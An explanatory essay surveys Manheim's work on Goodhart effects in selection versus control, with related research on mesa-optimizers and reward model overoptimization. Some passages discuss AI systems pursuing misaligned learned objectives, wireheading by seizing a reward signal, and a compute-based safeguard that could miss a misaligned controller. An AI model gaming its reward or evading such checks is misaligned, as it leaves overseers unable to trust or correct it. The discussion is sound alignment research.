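# David Manheim on selection, control and Goodhart effects in optimization

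## Goodhart's law and the two kinds of optimization

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, warning that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". Others have since applied the law far more widely. GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, gives the story of a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because officials graded it on how many it produced. The same thing can happen in machine learning, where engineers often train a system on something they can measure because they cannot measure what they want.

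In July 2019 David Manheim, who had written *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018) at the University of Haifa's School of Public Health, began a series of four short LessWrong posts called "Optimizing and Goodhart Effects - Clarifying Thoughts". He asked whether optimizing a proxy fails differently when an optimizer can try options freely and keep the best than when it must act in the world and accept each result. Part 1 (2 July) lays out that distinction. Part 2, *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, followed on 28 July. Parts 3 and 4, also from 2019, apply the ideas to rockets and then to machine-learning systems that themselves optimize. Manheim said he was writing mainly to clear up his own confusion, and he built on his paper with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law and an essay by Abram Demski on what optimization is.

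### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their model, a system can be in any of a set of states *s*. A decision-maker, called the regulator, has a goal *G(s)*, a number for how good each state really is. The regulator does not know *G* well enough to act on it, so it acts on a proxy *M(s)* instead. In the simplest version, the regulator permits only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*, and raising the threshold *c* means optimizing harder.

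Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Here

*M* = *G* + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution. A state with a very high proxy score probably has a high goal value, and it probably also had some luck. Suppose that *G* and the noise are independent, that *G* is normal too, and that both have mean zero and the same variance. The expected goal value at a proxy score *m* is then *m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise)), which comes to *m*/2. A state that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 5.

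The highest-scoring state is still the regulator's best choice, but a state that scores 12 has an expected goal value of 6, so the regulator would be wrong to expect 12. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because any inexact measure produces it. Garrabrant, who first proposed the four categories in December 2017, also thought it was by far the most benign.

Extremal Goodhart is worse than the effect of well-behaved noise alone, because extra optimization pressure eventually does harm instead of continuing to help a little. Hard optimization pushes a system into states unlike those in which people observed the proxy and the goal moving together. Taller people are generally better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant gave a geometric version. Suppose a proxy and a goal are correlated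 and normally distributed, but only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. If we draw *k* points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, increasing *k* at first finds points that are better on both counts. As *k* grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the place on the edge of the circle where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is zero. When the proxy has reached 99 percent of the radius, the goal cannot exceed about 14 percent of it, however strong the correlation was in the middle.

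Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal case into two types. In one, model insufficiency, the proxy was only ever approximately right. They write *M* = *G(s)* + *G′(s)*, where *G′* is an error caused by simplification or limited data that was small in the region already observed. Their machine-learning example is a model that omits the higher-order terms of a polynomial. For a numerical example, suppose the goal is *x* − 0.01*x*³, and an analyst who has only seen values of *x* between 0 and 1 uses *M* = *x*. The proxy is off by at most 0.01 in that range. Raising *x* to 10 gives a proxy score of 10 but a goal value of 0. The goal peaks at about 3.8, when *x* is near 5.8.

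In a regime change, the proxy may be exactly right where people observed it but wrong elsewhere, because the system behaves differently there. In the paper's formula, *G* equals *M* plus one constant when *M* is at or below some value *a*, and *M* plus a different constant above it. The relation between height and wind speed changes in this way above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Measuring instruments can produce the same effect if they read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. More careful analysis of the original data might have exposed the cubic term in the example above, but data from below the boundary layer will not show what happens above it.

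Both effects can arise when the regulator only picks among existing states, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The model may be right about the whole region, but enough windmills in one area can change the wind speed so much that the model no longer holds.

The paper distinguishes three forms of this, according to where in the causal chain the regulator steps in:

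- The regulator may act on a shared cause of proxy and goal. If two tests are correlated and a teacher drills general test-taking skill, scores on both may rise, but the remaining correlation between them rests on other factors and will probably be weaker.
- The regulator may act on an intermediate link between goal and proxy, which can raise the proxy and leave the goal where it was.
- Or the regulator may set the proxy directly, as a teacher does who simply changes the grades.

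Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart requires no uncertainty and no misunderstanding of the relationships, but a little later they attribute it to missing or mistaken causal understanding, or to lack of foresight. These claims seem to conflict. The best reading is probably that the planner can know the current wind perfectly, and the correlation will still break when the mills go up. Whether this surprises the planner depends on whether they also thought about the mills.

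In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. For example, people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Manheim leaves this case out of the sequence to keep the setting simple.

Garrabrant's 2017 list included a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other kinds. Causal Goodhart disappears if one only samples worlds in which the proxy happens to be high, without doing anything to make it high. Garrabrant's example was choosing an algorithm by its performance on some test inputs, in the hope that it will do well on others. Choosing an algorithm doesn't change how any of them performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise. Regressional Goodhart still can, since the best of many algorithms may have won partly by luck. The test already separates looking through options from acting on the world, but Garrabrant applied that distinction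 to one kind of failure, and Demski's essay turned it into a claim about optimizers.

### Selection and control

Manheim wrote that he and Garrabrant had struggled with this difference when they discussed their paper, until Demski clarified it. In the June essay *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that people were using "optimizer" for two quite different clusters of things. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski asked what sort of space this is.

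Manheim's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The program constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, and gets direct feedback in the form of a score. It repeats this many times, then outputs a single choice. It can construct any candidate in the space, and trying one does not make another better or worse. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way waste only computing time.

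His example of control, a term from control theory (the engineering of systems such as autopilots), is a heat-seeking missile. The missile has sensors and actuators and flies one path. Its guidance system gets partial feedback on the way, which may be very informative, but the full result arrives too late to act on. Each turn affects how well the flight goes and which turns are possible afterwards. The other paths in the "space of possibilities" are counterfactual, and an observer who wants to say how well the missile optimized has to decide which of them to count.

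The examples are clear enough. A definition is harder, and Demski tried several and found something wrong with each.

Demski first considered distinguishing selection from control by the quality of feedback, but this criterion has counterexamples in both directions. Under it, a search gets a perfect evaluation of any option it tries, and a controller does not. The criterion has some appeal because one can move gradually from one case to the other by changing the resources an evaluation requires. If evaluations require none, a program can check every option and output the best. If they require infinite resources, it has to produce a single good option without evaluating any, which is pure control. But Demski also counts stochastic gradient descent and chess programs as selection, although stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, works from imperfect feedback,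 and a chess program cannot directly evaluate how good a move is. A thermostat with a perfect reading of the room's temperature is still a controller.

The multi-armed bandit is a counterexample to distinguishing selection from control by whether choices change later choices. Under that definition, a problem is selection if every option remains available and keeps its value, whatever was tried before. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Pulling a lever doesn't change the average payout of any machine, so the definition counts this as selection. Demski considers it a control problem because the gambler wins or loses money on each pull, and so has to weigh learning about uncertain machines against playing the one that has done best so far.

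This suggested a third definition, in which selection is an offline algorithm and control an online one. With an offline algorithm, people care only about the end result, so they will run gradient descent for millions of steps before it does anything useful. With an online algorithm, they care about every outcome as it comes. Few engineers would train a network by gradient descent inside the live code of a website, because its performance can drop sharply for a while before it improves. Demski thought this was the best of his definitions. It helped him explain a confusion in his field, where researchers conceived reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, as an online method but now often use it offline to produce a finished agent. His counterexample was evolution by natural selection, which he considered obviously a selection process even though it looks much more like an online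 algorithm.

That counterexample is weaker than the others. As a commenter pointed out, natural selection fits Demski's list of features badly. It can make only local changes to existing organisms, the value of a change depends heavily on what evolved before, and there is no final output that the intermediate generations merely prepare for. Of the four features, only direct feedback is clearly present. If the commenter is right, natural selection is closer to control than its name implies, and the counterexample doesn't refute the offline/online definition. But Demski was also dissatisfied for a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. The difference between selection and control felt to him like one of type, closer to the difference between a map and the territory.

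The way the two processes nest shows what he meant. A chess program is a controller, since it has to play each game well and every move counts. It contains a search that evaluates a great many moves independently. The search finds moves that are good according to the program's model of the game, while the controller's success depends on the actual game. Demski observed that using a search this way is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller. A search can also contain a controller. A clever search algorithm has to pick which candidate to evaluate next, which is a small control problem because each evaluation uses computing time that it cannot get back.

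Demski therefore ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. One can treat any optimizer as selection by studying it from the inside, looking for its options, its evaluations and its goal. One can also treat it as control by studying it from the outside, asking only how well its one output does in the real environment. Machine-learning researchers treat a selection process as control whenever they measure how well a trained network performs on new data. For most objects one kind of analysis is more useful than the other, which is why the objects seem to fall into clusters. A game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis. Demski added that he was probably still somewhat confused about the matter.

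### A definition that leaves out controllers

Demski wrote the essay in reply to a definition of "optimizer" by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, is about what happens when training produces a system that itself optimizes for something. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A learning algorithm such as gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search, for instance by comparing plans, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*).

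A training process and the agent it produces can have different objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. The programmers reward it for reaching doors, but it may learn the objective of reaching red things instead. Nobody can tell from its performance which objective it has until it meets a maze with blue doors.

On this definition, a system is an optimizer only if it runs a search, whatever it accomplishes. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. Demski was happy to exclude bottle caps, but he objected that the definition also excludes far more capable things that do not search. A thermostat corrects the temperature through a feedback loop. A plant is like a very complex thermostat and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no explicit target inside it. A guided missile may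 even have a simple model of the world and a representation of its target, and still steer by fixed formulas (he was not sure how real missiles work). By the 2019 definition, none of these has a goal. A chess program does, because it searches, but Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere before that stage. A learned controller that does not search might be badly misaligned with what its designers wanted, although it could not plan a betrayal.

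Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. One of them endorsed the distinction in a comment under the essay and explained why the group had focused on search. He argued, with fairly low confidence, that a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective when given a very unfamiliar input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He would have preferred a definition based on behaviour alone, since behaviour is what causes harm, but the group had not managed to find one. Demski replied that controllers like the missile in his example, which have a model and an objective but do no search, might be simple enough for training to find. They would also use little computation, so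 a safeguard that penalized the heavy computation of an internal search could miss them.

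## Direct solution, selection and control, and how to measure optimization pressure

Manheim opened his series by describing the kinds of optimization needed to design and launch a rocket. Engineers begin with simplified mathematical models. They may decide that a Moon mission needs a rocket and a separate lander, and they settle on a class of flight paths. The functions in these models are usually smooth, so the engineers can differentiate them and solve for the optimum without comparing designs. Manheim called this direct solution and added it to selection and control as a third kind of optimization.

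The engineers then simulate many possible rockets and flights, for instance to find a design that carries enough fuel plus a margin for error, but not much more. They may use gradient descent, simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm. All three methods construct candidates and score them, so this stage is selection.

After that they build real rockets and test them, often to destruction. They can still learn from each trial and try again, but every trial uses up hardware, so they choose their tests carefully. Between tests they go back to the simulation, either to check that a modified design is still near the optimum or to correct the simulation and search again. Manheim described this stage as optimization and control in tandem.

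The flight itself is control. The guidance system fires the engines to keep the rocket near a path the engineers chose in advance. It probably can't switch to a different path, such as orbiting twice before landing, even if that would be better. A more complex rocket's guidance system might detect that the engines are delivering 98 percent of the expected thrust and plan with that figure instead.

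Finding out how good an option is takes more resources at each stage. Solving an equation takes no trials, simulated trials take few resources, physical trials take many, and in flight the only trial is the mission. Manheim therefore saw something of a continuum between selection and control, with direct solution as an additional extreme. Demski had described a similar range, from evaluations that use no resources to ones that would use infinite resources.

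The two ends are closer together than this order implies. Demski noted in *Selection vs Control* that when evaluation is infeasible, an optimizer may still know something about its objective, such as the source code, and has to pick a good option from that alone. An engineer who solves an equation does much the same. Manheim placed rocket guidance nearer to direct solution than to simulation because it has to calculate each command in real time from simplified physics, even though mistakes are most serious in flight.

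A small function can illustrate all three kinds. Suppose someone wants the largest value of *x*(10 − *x*). Calculus gives the answer directly, because the slope, 10 − 2*x*, is zero at *x* = 5, where the function equals 25. Gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, instead starts at some value of *x* and repeatedly adds a fraction of the slope. From 0, with a step size of 0.1, it goes to 1, 1.8 and 2.44, and reaches 4.94 after twenty steps. The function's values at the first four points are 0, 9, 14.76 and 18.45, but the low values don't matter because only the final *x* will be used.

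Now suppose that *x* is the setting of a valve in a running factory, and *x*(10 − *x*) is what the factory earns each hour. If a controller adjusts the valve once an hour by the same rule, the factory earns about 42 in the first four hours. It would have earned 100 with the valve set to 5 from the start. A search program can try *x* = 20 and discard it, but if a controller tried it, the factory would lose 200 in that hour.

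The program and the factory use the same rule to update *x*. They differ in whether anyone has to bear the consequences of the intermediate values. In Part 2 of *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim wrote that gradient descent is somewhat closer to control than direct solution is, because it moves through the space step by step, but that it is still selection in almost all actual applications.

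### Two later alternatives

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If somebody overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still reaches the same answer. The gradient ascent above has this property too. If we reset *x* to 9, the next values are 8.2 and 7.56, and *x* continues back toward 5.

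A commenter objected that a program can also maximize a function without iterating, by differentiating it symbolically and solving for the point where the slope is zero. Such a program doesn't recover from disturbances. If an error changes the derivative from 10 − 2*x* to 10 − 4*x*, it outputs 2.5 instead of 5. Flint agreed that people would normally call this optimization and that his definition didn't match that usage. He added that purely non-iterative methods are rare in practice, since even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers typically find by iterating. The commenter replied that those iterations solve a subproblem, not the original one. Manheim pointed out that the symbolic method was an example of what he calls direct solution, in which the optimizer relies entirely on its model of the problem. The exchange is a good argument for keeping direct solution as a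 third category, whether or not one accepts Flint's definition.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) distinguishes optimizers that search among actual things from those that search a representation of them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, or they can weigh every rock, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The search can follow the same steps in both cases. The spreadsheet can be reused for other questions, but it adds sources of error, since the scale may drift or someone may pick up the wrong rock at the end.

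Manheim commented that this was a better-written version of his own point. He thought it left out the resources each sample requires, and he noted that most optimization alternates between a model and the world, as the engineers do when they test their rockets.

### Counting optimization in bits

Knowing what kind of optimizer is at work doesn't tell an engineer how hard it has pushed on its proxy. The best-known measure comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

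optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimizer exerted 10 bits of optimization pressure, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. One in a million is about 20 bits.

The measure fits random sampling well because its baseline is a random draw. Someone who draws 1,024 options and keeps the best can expect to land around the top thousandth, or about 10 bits, and each extra bit takes twice as many draws. Garrabrant sometimes used "*n* bits of optimization" to mean sampling 2ⁿ points. But he doubted this was a good model of most optimization, and asked on LessWrong how gradient descent interacts with Goodhart's law.

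Manheim had the same doubt. Gradient descent compares nearby points and zooms in, and it may ignore everything else, so it never ranks the whole space. One optimizer might find the precise top of a small hill, while another finds only an approximate location on a much higher one. Manheim considered the second clearly more powerful, but he did not know how to capture that.

He also thought that the space of states was itself a difficult notion. Suppose gradient ascent on *x*(10 − *x*) stops at 4.9. Only values from 4.9 to 5.1 are at least as good. If *x* could have been anything from 0 to 10, that is one in 50 of the possible values, or 5.6 bits. If the range was 0 to 1,000, the same result counts as 12.3 bits, although the program did the same work.

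The complaint about the two hills seems weaker. Yudkowsky's measure ranks outcomes, but the optimizer doesn't need to have ranked or even looked at them. Fewer states are better than the rough spot on the higher hill, so that spot gets more bits, as Manheim wanted. A commenter told Manheim that the definition still made sense, and that the problem was the underlying picture of optimization as random search. Manheim agreed that the definition was theoretically correct. In practice, though, nobody can count the better states in a huge space that the search never explored. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that exact calculation is impossible for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal standard.

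Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected instead that his formula ignores the number of trials and the shape of the landscape. If both results are equally rare, a program that climbs the only hill in one space gets as many bits as one that finds the highest of many peaks in another. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which depends on who is searching. By his measure, calculus and gradient ascent get the same score for finding the same *x*. A later commenter suggested reserving "power" for the result and using "effort" or "pressure" for the work of a particular search method.

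With a controller such as Demski's missile, the number of bits also depends on which of the paths not taken the observer counts.

### Signs of excessive pressure

Manheim had no usable number for optimization pressure, so he suggested warning signs. One is a proxy value that is extreme compared with most of the search space. If the peak is very tall and narrow, the search may have found something strange instead of something better. Another is an extreme input. For example, a designer who cuts weight aggressively because light rockets are cheaper may introduce a structural weakness that appears only in untested conditions.

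But Manheim did not think a long search was a warning sign, since it may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient. His "pressure" is therefore closer to what the commenter called power, because it concerns where the search ended up and not how much work it took.

These signs also don't reveal causal Goodhart. If someone wants as much water in a cup as possible, adding too much makes it overflow. But they might instead break the cup against a wall while moving it to catch more water. Manheim observed that this second failure takes little optimization pressure, because the harm comes from interfering with something new.

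One reader questioned his claim about long searches by bringing up early stopping, where engineers halt a network's training because going further would make it worse on new data. The length of a search therefore seems to matter. The reader guessed that a longer search is more likely to end on a tall, narrow peak, and someone replied in the thread that early stopping was a good point. The two views are compatible if the method stays fixed, since more steps usually mean more pressure when one program trains one network. A thousand steps of gradient descent can't be compared with a thousand random draws in this way.

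Another reader proposed using entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A network's weights start as a draw from a broad distribution and end up in a narrower one, so the narrowing could measure how much optimization took place. Manheim replied that this wouldn't let us compare different types of optimization in a straightforward way. Lucky starting values can also make a search converge unreasonably fast, so the result depends on both the algorithm and the space.

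### Two routes to the same proxy score

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the mesa-optimizer paper, and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen had already tried to answer Garrabrant's question with an experiment. To represent the goal, they used a small neural network as the true utility function. It had ten inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and one output. Networks with random weights turned out to be so smooth and alike that a proxy could learn them easily, so they first trained this one on 1,023 random data points for 5,000 steps of gradient descent.

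The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained for 1,000 steps on the true utility of just 50 random points. They then drew one million random points and made an optimized version of each by taking 50 gradient steps on the proxy. They grouped the original and optimized points by proxy score, in narrow bands with a radius of 0.01, and compared the average true utility within each band. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

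At equal proxy scores, the gradient-optimized points were fairly consistently worse on the true utility than the random ones. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true utility at the sampled points instead of its values. With this change, the gradient-optimized points did significantly better than the random ones.

They also checked their method. The average proxy scores of the two groups within a band differed by at most about 0.01, so the grouping introduced little error. When they replaced gradient steps with keeping the best of 100 random points, the result was the same as for single random points with the same proxy score. The theory predicts this, and it supports Manheim's claim about long searches. With random sampling, the number of draws makes no further difference once we know the score.

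One answer to Garrabrant's question may explain why gradient steps behave differently. If the proxy is the true utility plus an error, its slope is the sum of their slopes. When the error's slope is larger, gradient ascent mostly climbs the error, and it can find narrow peaks of error that random draws would rarely hit. Training the proxy on slopes should make the error's slope small, so most steps would climb the true utility. That would explain the reversal.

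This was a small experiment on artificial functions, and some people in the discussion thought random functions were the wrong setting for realistic Goodhart effects. Manheim had tried something similar with random polynomials but got nothing useful from it. He wanted to conclude that little can be learned from such simulations, but admitted that this was "heavily motivated reasoning". Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to measuring optimization pressure by the proxy score alone. Two methods can reach the same score with different results for the goal, and which method does better can depend on how the proxy was made.

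### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made a similar comparison with language models at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Companies often improve such models with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its score is the proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these pairs.

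They optimized against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to gradually change the language model's weights. They measured the amount of optimization in each case by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how much the new distribution of answers differs from the original model's. This is closely related to the entropy measure that Manheim had rejected, because the KL divergence equals the loss of entropy when the original distribution is uniform.

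For best-of-*n*, they calculated it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. With 1,024 answers, this comes to 5.9, or 8.6 in bits, a little below the 10 bits of Yudkowsky's measure. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these two curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. With *α* = 10 and *β* = 1, the first curve is *x*(10 − *x*) again, so the gold reward peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to zero at 10. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

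At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning usually made less progress than best-of-*n* and also did less of the later damage. Best-of-*n* stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the previous one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A change to the model can raise the divergence without affecting either reward, and a very small, targeted change can affect behaviour a great deal.

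Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence works well as a measure of optimization pressure within any one method but should not be used to compare methods. Manheim raised the same objection to entropy. When they compared reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold reward as best-of-*n*, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

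Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, as optimization moved the answers away from those on which the proxy had trained. With well-behaved noise alone, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy. They also found that adding a penalty for KL divergence to reinforcement learning had the same effect on gold reward as early stopping, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

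*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model.

The inefficiency that Gao and colleagues measured in reinforcement learning probably comes from the training process. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-*n* comes asymptotically close to the best possible policy within a KL limit when rewards are bounded. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that is nearly identical to that optimum. Reinforcement learning would therefore hardly differ from best-of-*n* if it found the optimum.

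Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log *M* by only about 40 percent.

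Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The predicted dependence on data fitted well both for best-of-*n* and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring answers. But this idealized form only reweights answers from the original model. They did not train a new policy, so their result doesn't contradict the difference Gao and colleagues found in actual training.

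Researchers still use these measures, though some compare them more carefully than others. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats optimization pressure as equal across reward models when *n* is equal, which is reasonable because the search method is the same throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways to optimize: training weights, selecting outputs and changing prompts. It warns that the gap between proxy and true reward depends on the proxy's units, and that what an algorithm finds depends on its search procedure and budget.

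Both best-of-*n* and this kind of reinforcement learning are selection in Manheim's sense, since the engineers care only about the final answer or model. The comparison therefore tests the measure of optimization pressure but cannot show whether selection and control fail differently. Testing that would require an optimizer whose actions change the situations it faces next. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies such a case, a robot planner that, while operating, exploits rewards learned from human preferences. It notes that earlier work on overoptimization looked at language models and reinforcement-learning policies instead.

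## How Goodhart effects differ between selection and control

According to Manheim, a selection process samples options without affecting the larger system, while a controller can't find out what a point is like without going there. If the controller is an embedded agent (part of the world it models) and has enough influence to change that world, it may be unable to reset and try again. Manheim thought this explained why people might worry more about control than about selection.

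A controller may have to try a setting to learn its effect and still be able to reverse it, though. The factory controller has to turn the valve to 20 to learn what happens there, and the factory loses 200. An hour later, it can turn the valve back to 5 and carry on as before. If the setting of 20 had burst a pipe, going back to 5 wouldn't repair it. Rocket tests are a similar in-between case. Each one uses up hardware, but Manheim still counted them as selection because a test has almost no lasting effect on anything else.

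Manheim applied the same idea to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People expect an oracle to be safer than other AIs because it can search through possible answers without affecting the world, but he didn't think this solved the problem. If an oracle is powerful and people rely on it, they will act on its answers, and some of those actions will be irreversible. The oracle and its users then form a controller, even if the oracle alone is not one.

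### Three effects in a rocket programme

Manheim's examples of regressional Goodhart come from the design stages. Engineers searching for the flight path that uses the least fuel might find a slingshot around the Sun, which could burn or crush the astronauts. They might also find a path that works only if the planets are in exactly the predicted positions, or a rocket whose shape leaves no room for people.

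"Regressional" seems the wrong label for the slingshot. With well-behaved noise, the highest-scoring option is still the best choice, though less good than it looks, but a path that kills the crew is not the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant had already discussed goals that depend on a factor the proxy leaves out. They call the effect regressional if that factor is distributed like ordinary error, and extremal if it is distributed differently. Solar heat hardly varies among normal routes to the Moon but is overwhelming on a route that passes close to the Sun, so the slingshot is a case of extremal Goodhart.

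Manheim expected less regressional Goodhart during the flight, because the guidance system has a very narrow goal, which the engineers chose during design. But this only moves the problem to the design stage, so if the engineers chose the slingshot, good guidance will take the crew to the Sun.

Manheim attributed extremal Goodhart to a faulty model in every case. Engineers test rockets partly to catch such faults, but they can only test the conditions they think of. A rocket designed with too little structural weight may pass every test and break up later. A guidance system that stays near its planned path is less likely to reach an extreme by itself. An unexpected change can still push it into one, and it will then keep optimizing with a model that no longer applies.

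Manheim illustrated causal Goodhart with rocket testing. Each test launch is supposed to sample how a design performs in space, but enough launches change the conditions there by leaving debris, which makes later tests more likely to end in a collision. A design that fails a later test may therefore be no worse than one that passed an earlier test.

Causal failures also need little optimization pressure. In the cup example from *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, someone who overfills the cup can pour some out, but someone who breaks it against a wall can't undo that, even if the cup was only half full. Simulating the move first won't help if the simulation is wrong about its effects.

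Manheim tentatively concluded that regressional and extremal Goodhart effects are especially harmful in selection and may be less worrying in control, where causal Goodhart effects seem more critical. A search that compares a huge number of options has many chances to find one that scores well by luck or is a strange extreme. A controller changes its surroundings as it acts and often can't restore them.

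### Intervention and irreversibility

This conclusion depends partly on how causal Goodhart is defined. In the 2019 series, Manheim described it as being, by default, about irreversible change. In the 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant tied it to intervention by the regulator, and an intervention's effects don't have to be permanent.

Their examples show that a causal Goodhart effect can be reversible and that an irreversible effect need not be causal. If too many windmills slow the wind, the planner can take some down and the wind will recover. A teacher who changed the grades can restore them from the records. Both cases are causal Goodhart. If a rocket with a hidden weakness breaks up on its first crewed flight, the loss is permanent, but the flight didn't change how weight relates to strength. This is extremal Goodhart, because the design was outside the range that the engineers understood.

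Intervention and irreversibility are better treated separately, because intervention is one way a proxy can fail, while irreversibility makes any failure worse. Manheim's conclusion then still holds, but for a slightly different reason. Controllers intervene all the time and a search inside a simulation doesn't, so controllers run into causal Goodhart more often. Whether they can recover matters just as much for the other Goodhart effects.

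### Does a controller have a proxy?

Demski replied to Manheim that it might make most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. All four categories require a system that is clearly optimizing a proxy. With a selection process, an observer can compare the score it uses with what the process seems to be for. With a controller, the observer sees it steering the world toward a narrow set of outcomes and infers that those outcomes are its goal, which leaves no separate proxy to compare with the goal.

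Demski considered a possible exception, a controller whose code contains an explicit utility function that conflicts with its intended purpose. He was inclined to call this misspecification rather than Goodhart's law. He also couldn't think why a controller would need an explicit utility function unless it ran a search internally, as a planning algorithm does, in which case the categories would apply to that search. He thought causal Goodhart also applied to such a search, as a mistake in the model it uses to choose actions.

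Reinforcement learning was a harder case, because the system responds to a definite reward signal and nobody has to guess what it is optimizing. It can fail by wireheading, or taking control of the signal instead of doing what the signal is supposed to reward. Demski had never been comfortable putting wireheading in any of the four categories, and he wondered whether he had been applying the selection/control distinction without realizing it.

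Wireheading may be closest to the form of causal Goodhart in which the regulator sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. But Manheim and Garrabrant restricted that example to a teacher who is the regulator. If the teacher is someone else whose behaviour the regulator wants to influence, the case is adversarial. Wireheading could therefore belong in either category, depending on whether we treat the system as the optimizer or as another agent whose behaviour its designers want to influence.

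Demski called his whole argument vague and said he endorsed it only weakly. Manheim agreed that any gap between intent and outcome in a control system is an alignment problem, and that this makes overoptimization different in such systems. He still thought the connections were worth drawing, especially for wireheading, mesa-optimizers and causal failures. He was writing the series largely because of the vagueness, and he invited anyone less confused to write their own explanation.

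Demski then partly withdrew his claim because he thought the categories could apply to controllers, but in a more complex way. In selection, the system has access to the proxy and not to the true value. Wireheading makes sense only if the system has partial access to the true value and cuts that connection. He added that he hadn't thought before to ask whether the four types apply equally well to selection and control.

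The example of a thermostat suggests that Manheim was right to withdraw the claim. A thermostat doesn't search, but its designer wants a warm room and it acts on a sensor reading, so it has a goal and a proxy in the ordinary sense. Suppose the heater stands right next to the sensor. The reading reaches 20 degrees while the rest of the room is still cold, and the heating switches off. The reading matched the room's temperature until the thermostat acted on it. This is causal Goodhart in a simple controller, without strong pressure or permanent damage.

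### Light and heavy tails

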